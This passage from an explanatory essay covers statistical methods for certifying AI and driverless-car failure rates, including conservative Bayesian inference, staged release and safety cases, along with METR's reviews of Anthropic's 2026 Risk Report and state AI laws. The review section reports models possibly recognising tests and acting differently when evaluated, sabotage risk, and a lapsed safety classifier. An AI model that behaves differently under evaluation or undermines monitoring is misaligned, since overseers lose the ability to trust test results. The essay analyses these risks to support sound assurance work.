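The third premise is false for many rare situations. Developers can stage some of them thousands of times and observe others in "shadow mode", where a new component runs alongside the old one but nothing acts on its output. Herd and colleagues describe this as a way to collect evidence from real use without affecting safety. If a chatbot service handles a billion messages a day and one in 10,000 is relevant, a new version running in shadow mode would process 2,995 target cases in less than an hour. That is enough for a limit of 0.1%, provided that a classifier can find the cases and a grader can judge the answers. As with replay, users can't react to the new answers, and shadow mode can't provide cases of a situation that has never occurred.

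The first premise assumes that a certificate must set a strict and permanent limit. A developer could claim less, for example that the system fails in under 10% of target cases, or that it is safe enough for the next 100 encounters. Such claims need far fewer cases, but they may be too weak to justify the planned release.

Formal proof is an exception to the second premise. A proof that a car's control software never moves the car while the detector reports a stopped school bus covers every input, including untested ones. But the proof doesn't show that the detector detects every bus. If the detector misses 1% of stopped buses, the car can still pass those buses illegally. Proof is therefore most useful for simple components that can prevent harm on their own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could have a separate safety system that stops the car, which engineers could verify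 by conventional methods if it contains no machine learning.

Evidence about mechanisms can weaken the fourth premise. If developers know how a failure arises, they can check the relevant step in the target situation instead of waiting for failures. They can also cap how much more likely the change makes any answer, which limits how far the failure rate can rise, regardless of the source data. But developers have little such knowledge about the internal workings of large language models, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes as not interpretable in causal terms. Knowing how a treatment helps also doesn't rule out a separate route to harm, as the deaths after Elevidys treatment showed.

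The argument therefore fails for moderate limits in situations that developers can stage or observe, but holds for strict limits in situations without precedent, unless a proof or a cap on the change covers the whole route to harm. Even relying on the 2,995 cases requires assumptions, such as that the classifier doesn't miss the hardest conversations, but developers can test those assumptions by checking a random sample by hand.

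### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers who can't avoid an untested assumption can at least assume as little as possible. Most Bayesian methods need a complete prior, and with few cases its exact shape can determine the result. In 2011, Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior. The assessor specifies that part, and the method gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with it could produce.

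Suppose the chatbot's developer is 90% confident that the failure rate in the target situation is at most 1%, doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is distributed, and wants to show that the rate is below 5%. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly 1% and 10% on a rate just above 5%. Any other consistent prior would give more confidence that the rate is below 5% after tests with no failures, because a system with a rate below 1% would be more likely to pass, and one with a rate further above 5% would be less likely to.

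Let ε be the rate the assessor believes in, θ the prior confidence in it, b the safety limit and n the number of clean tests. The confidence that the failure rate is below b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After 20 clean tests, the chatbot's figures are 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736 and 0.1 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.036, so the confidence is 0.736 / (0.736 + 0.036), or about 95%. The table shows how the number of cases needed depends on the prior confidence. An ordinary test needs 59 cases.

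| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1% | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence that it is below 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 19 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 10% | 125 |

The method is conservative about everything except the 90% figure. A chatbot that fails 5% of the time has a 38% chance of passing all 19 tests. A clean test record also can't support a claim stricter than the assessor's initial 1%, because the worst-case prior always allows the failure rate to be exactly 1%.

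Zhao and colleagues would take the 90% from the record of similar systems, using the share of those that passed the same checks and turned out to be free of safety faults. Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods. But showing that each of those eight systems fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 cases without a failure per system, and their record is relevant only if the new system resembles them. The method therefore still relies on evidence from other systems, though readers can see exactly which number to question.

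One failure can eliminate the advantage. Suppose the developer also assumes that every system of this kind fails at least 0.1% of the time. If one of the 20 tests fails, the confidence falls from 95% to 32%. Reaching 95% again would take 94 cases in total, compared with 93 in an ordinary test that allows one failure. The worst prior is now one in which a good chatbot would fail only 0.1% of the time, so the observed failure is strong evidence that the chatbot is bad.

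#### Driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to Kalra and Paddock's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An ordinary test of that limit requires 275 million miles without a death. With their method, the test requires only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

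Here too, the saving in miles disappears after a death. For a stricter limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with one death would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. The researchers defend the higher figure on public safety grounds.

They also extended the method to software updates. The assessor states their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again uses the worst prior that fits. In the table, the old version has just enough clean evidence to pass with the 90% prior (69 million miles for the cars and 20 cases for the chatbot).

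| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean chatbot cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 |
| 80% | 170 million | 50 |

A 1% doubt about the update increases the miles required by more than a quarter. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did, because the 90% prior applied only to the old version and carries over only to the extent that the assessor trusts the update.

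The worst prior can also give unreasonable results. If the old chatbot had passed 1,000 cases instead of 20, the new version would need 285 clean cases at 80% confidence, compared with 59 for an ordinary test. The long clean record suggests that the old version has a failure rate well below 1%, and under the worst prior, the update is then one of the 20% that made things worse. In such a case, an assessor would do better to test the new version without using the old version's record.

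### Four forms of certificate

A certificate doesn't have to be a single number that applies everywhere and forever. The table compares four forms.

| Form | What it promises | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute bound | The failure rate is below b | About 3/b clean cases that represent real use |
| Bound conditional on drift | The failure rate is below b if the target is at most k times worse than the source | Good source data and a reason to believe in k |
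| Limited exposure | Failures are unlikely, or few, over the next m encounters | A way to count encounters and stop |
| Staged release | Wider use only after clean operation | Quick detection of failures and the authority to stop |

The chatbot's source data, with 10 failures in 1,000 cases, can support a conditional bound on the target's failure rate without any target tests. The upper bound on the source's failure rate is 1.7% at 95% confidence. The developer can therefore certify that the target's rate is below 5%, provided that it is no more than 2.9 times the source's. The source data don't need to be discounted, because the factor of 2.9 already allows for the difference between source and target. Stating the condition makes clear what the developer has not shown, and quoting the 5% without it is misleading.

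#### Limiting exposure

A promise about a small number of encounters can be much stronger than one about the failure rate. If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n tests and then fails at least once in the next m encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]

The probability that a system passes the tests and then fails is small if its failure rate p is very low, because it rarely fails, and also if p is high, because it rarely passes the tests. The table gives the maximum of this probability over all values of p, so no prior over p is needed.

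| Clean tests | Next 10 encounters | Next 100 | Next 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 11% | 50% | 87% |
| 299 | 1.2% | 11% | 50% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |

As a rough rule, keeping this risk near 1% takes about 30 clean tests for each encounter the certificate covers. Like a false-pass rate, the 1% figure describes the whole procedure, not the chance that a system that has already passed will fail. The tests must also be representative of the encounters. For a situation that occurs only a few times a year, a limit of ten encounters may be practical, and the developer can renew the certificate as evidence comes in. But the limit gives little reassurance if one failure could be catastrophic.

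#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer expands use of a system only after it has run without failure. After 30 tests without a failure, the developer might allow 30 real encounters, then 60, then 120 and so on, and stop at the end of any stage in which the system failed. The table compares the average number of failures by the time a staged release stops or reaches 10,000 encounters with the average when the system is released to all 10,000 at once.

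| True failure rate | Failures if released at once | Failures in a staged release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.5 |

Staged release doesn't require the developer to know the failure rate beforehand, and each stage adds direct evidence. It is therefore the best option for many situations that can't be reproduced in a test, as long as people can survive and repair a few failures.

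A staged rollout works only if someone notices the failures before the next stage begins. The early users or places must also resemble the later ones, since driving in dry cities doesn't show that a fleet is safe in snowy ones. Some failures appear only at scale, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

Updates between stages are also a problem, because part of the clean record belongs to older versions. Zhao and colleagues warn against judging the latest version by a trend of improvement. Even if most updates make a car safer, one can make it much worse, and the trend will not show this until the next failure. They make the same objection to counting how often human safety drivers take over, a common measure of progress. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, and they may become less alert as the car improves.

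### How a safety case combines numbers and argument

A certificate usually needs supporting claims that statistics alone can't establish. Engineers set these out in a safety case, which commonly consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. According to Herd and colleagues, industrial safety cases typically have numbers for some components and rely on qualitative reasoning for the rest.

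For the chatbot, the main claim might be that it fails in fewer than 1% of conversations with users who show signs of mania. This depends on four other claims, to which the developer might assign these levels of confidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure rate on cases like those in the test is below 1% | 299 clean tests | 95% |
| The test cases represent real conversations | Clinicians' comparison of samples | 90% |
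| The grader recognises failures | Check against expert ratings | 95% |
| The model in use is the one that was tested | Release records | 99% |

If the developer treats all four as probabilities, the doubts add up to at most 21%, so the confidence in the main claim is at least 79%. More tests could remove at most five percentage points of that doubt. The largest part comes from a judgement about whether the cases are representative, and a report giving only the test result would leave that judgement out.

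Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications use another company's model, which may change without notice. The fourth claim in the table can then suddenly become false. The paper proposes continuously updating the safety case with results from testing and monitoring, and keeping verified versions in a registry that regulators and auditors can use.

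### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a leading AI company makes such an argument. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims, whose headings use words such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of numerical bounds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". It also notes that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, which it had not noticed at its earlier assessment. An assurance that relies on a safeguard therefore needs regular evidence that the safeguard is running.

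Verbal ratings of likelihood are hard to combine. Anthropic rates unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each of the two "unlikely" arguments would reduce a 50% chance to 20%, and each of the two "somewhat unlikely" ones would reduce it to 35%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 2%. But if all four depend on the model not recognising tests, the true figure could be 20% or more. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that the model may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

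METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

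The last point is the most serious for a certificate, because an assessment that would probably give the same verdict for a dangerous model has a high false-pass rate, even when the verdict is correct. METR's reason for agreeing also applies only while models aren't capable of causing a catastrophe. Such a model is safe in that respect however it behaves in rare situations, but this is little evidence about the next, more capable model. METR had accepted a similar argument a year earlier. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in which Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at very low but not negligible and extended that assessment to future models within a stated scope.

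The October review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little protection if outside experts and the developer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

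When the evidence is insufficient, a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and keeps the old behaviour. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be reasonable for a company whose competitors would continue anyway, but a safety assessment that can't stop a release doesn't work as a certificate.

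### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must explain in it how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The law defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but does not set a maximum probability for one. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

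SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This is probably the provision closest to a rule about certificates. A developer does not have to publish a numerical bound, but if it published one while hiding a doubtful assumption about drift, it might struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

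New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

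Independent audits could make certificates more credible, because an outsider can check whether the test cases were representative and whether the developer settled the rules before testing. But auditors can enforce a limit on failures only if someone has set one. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the limit, while California's approach leaves it to the developer.
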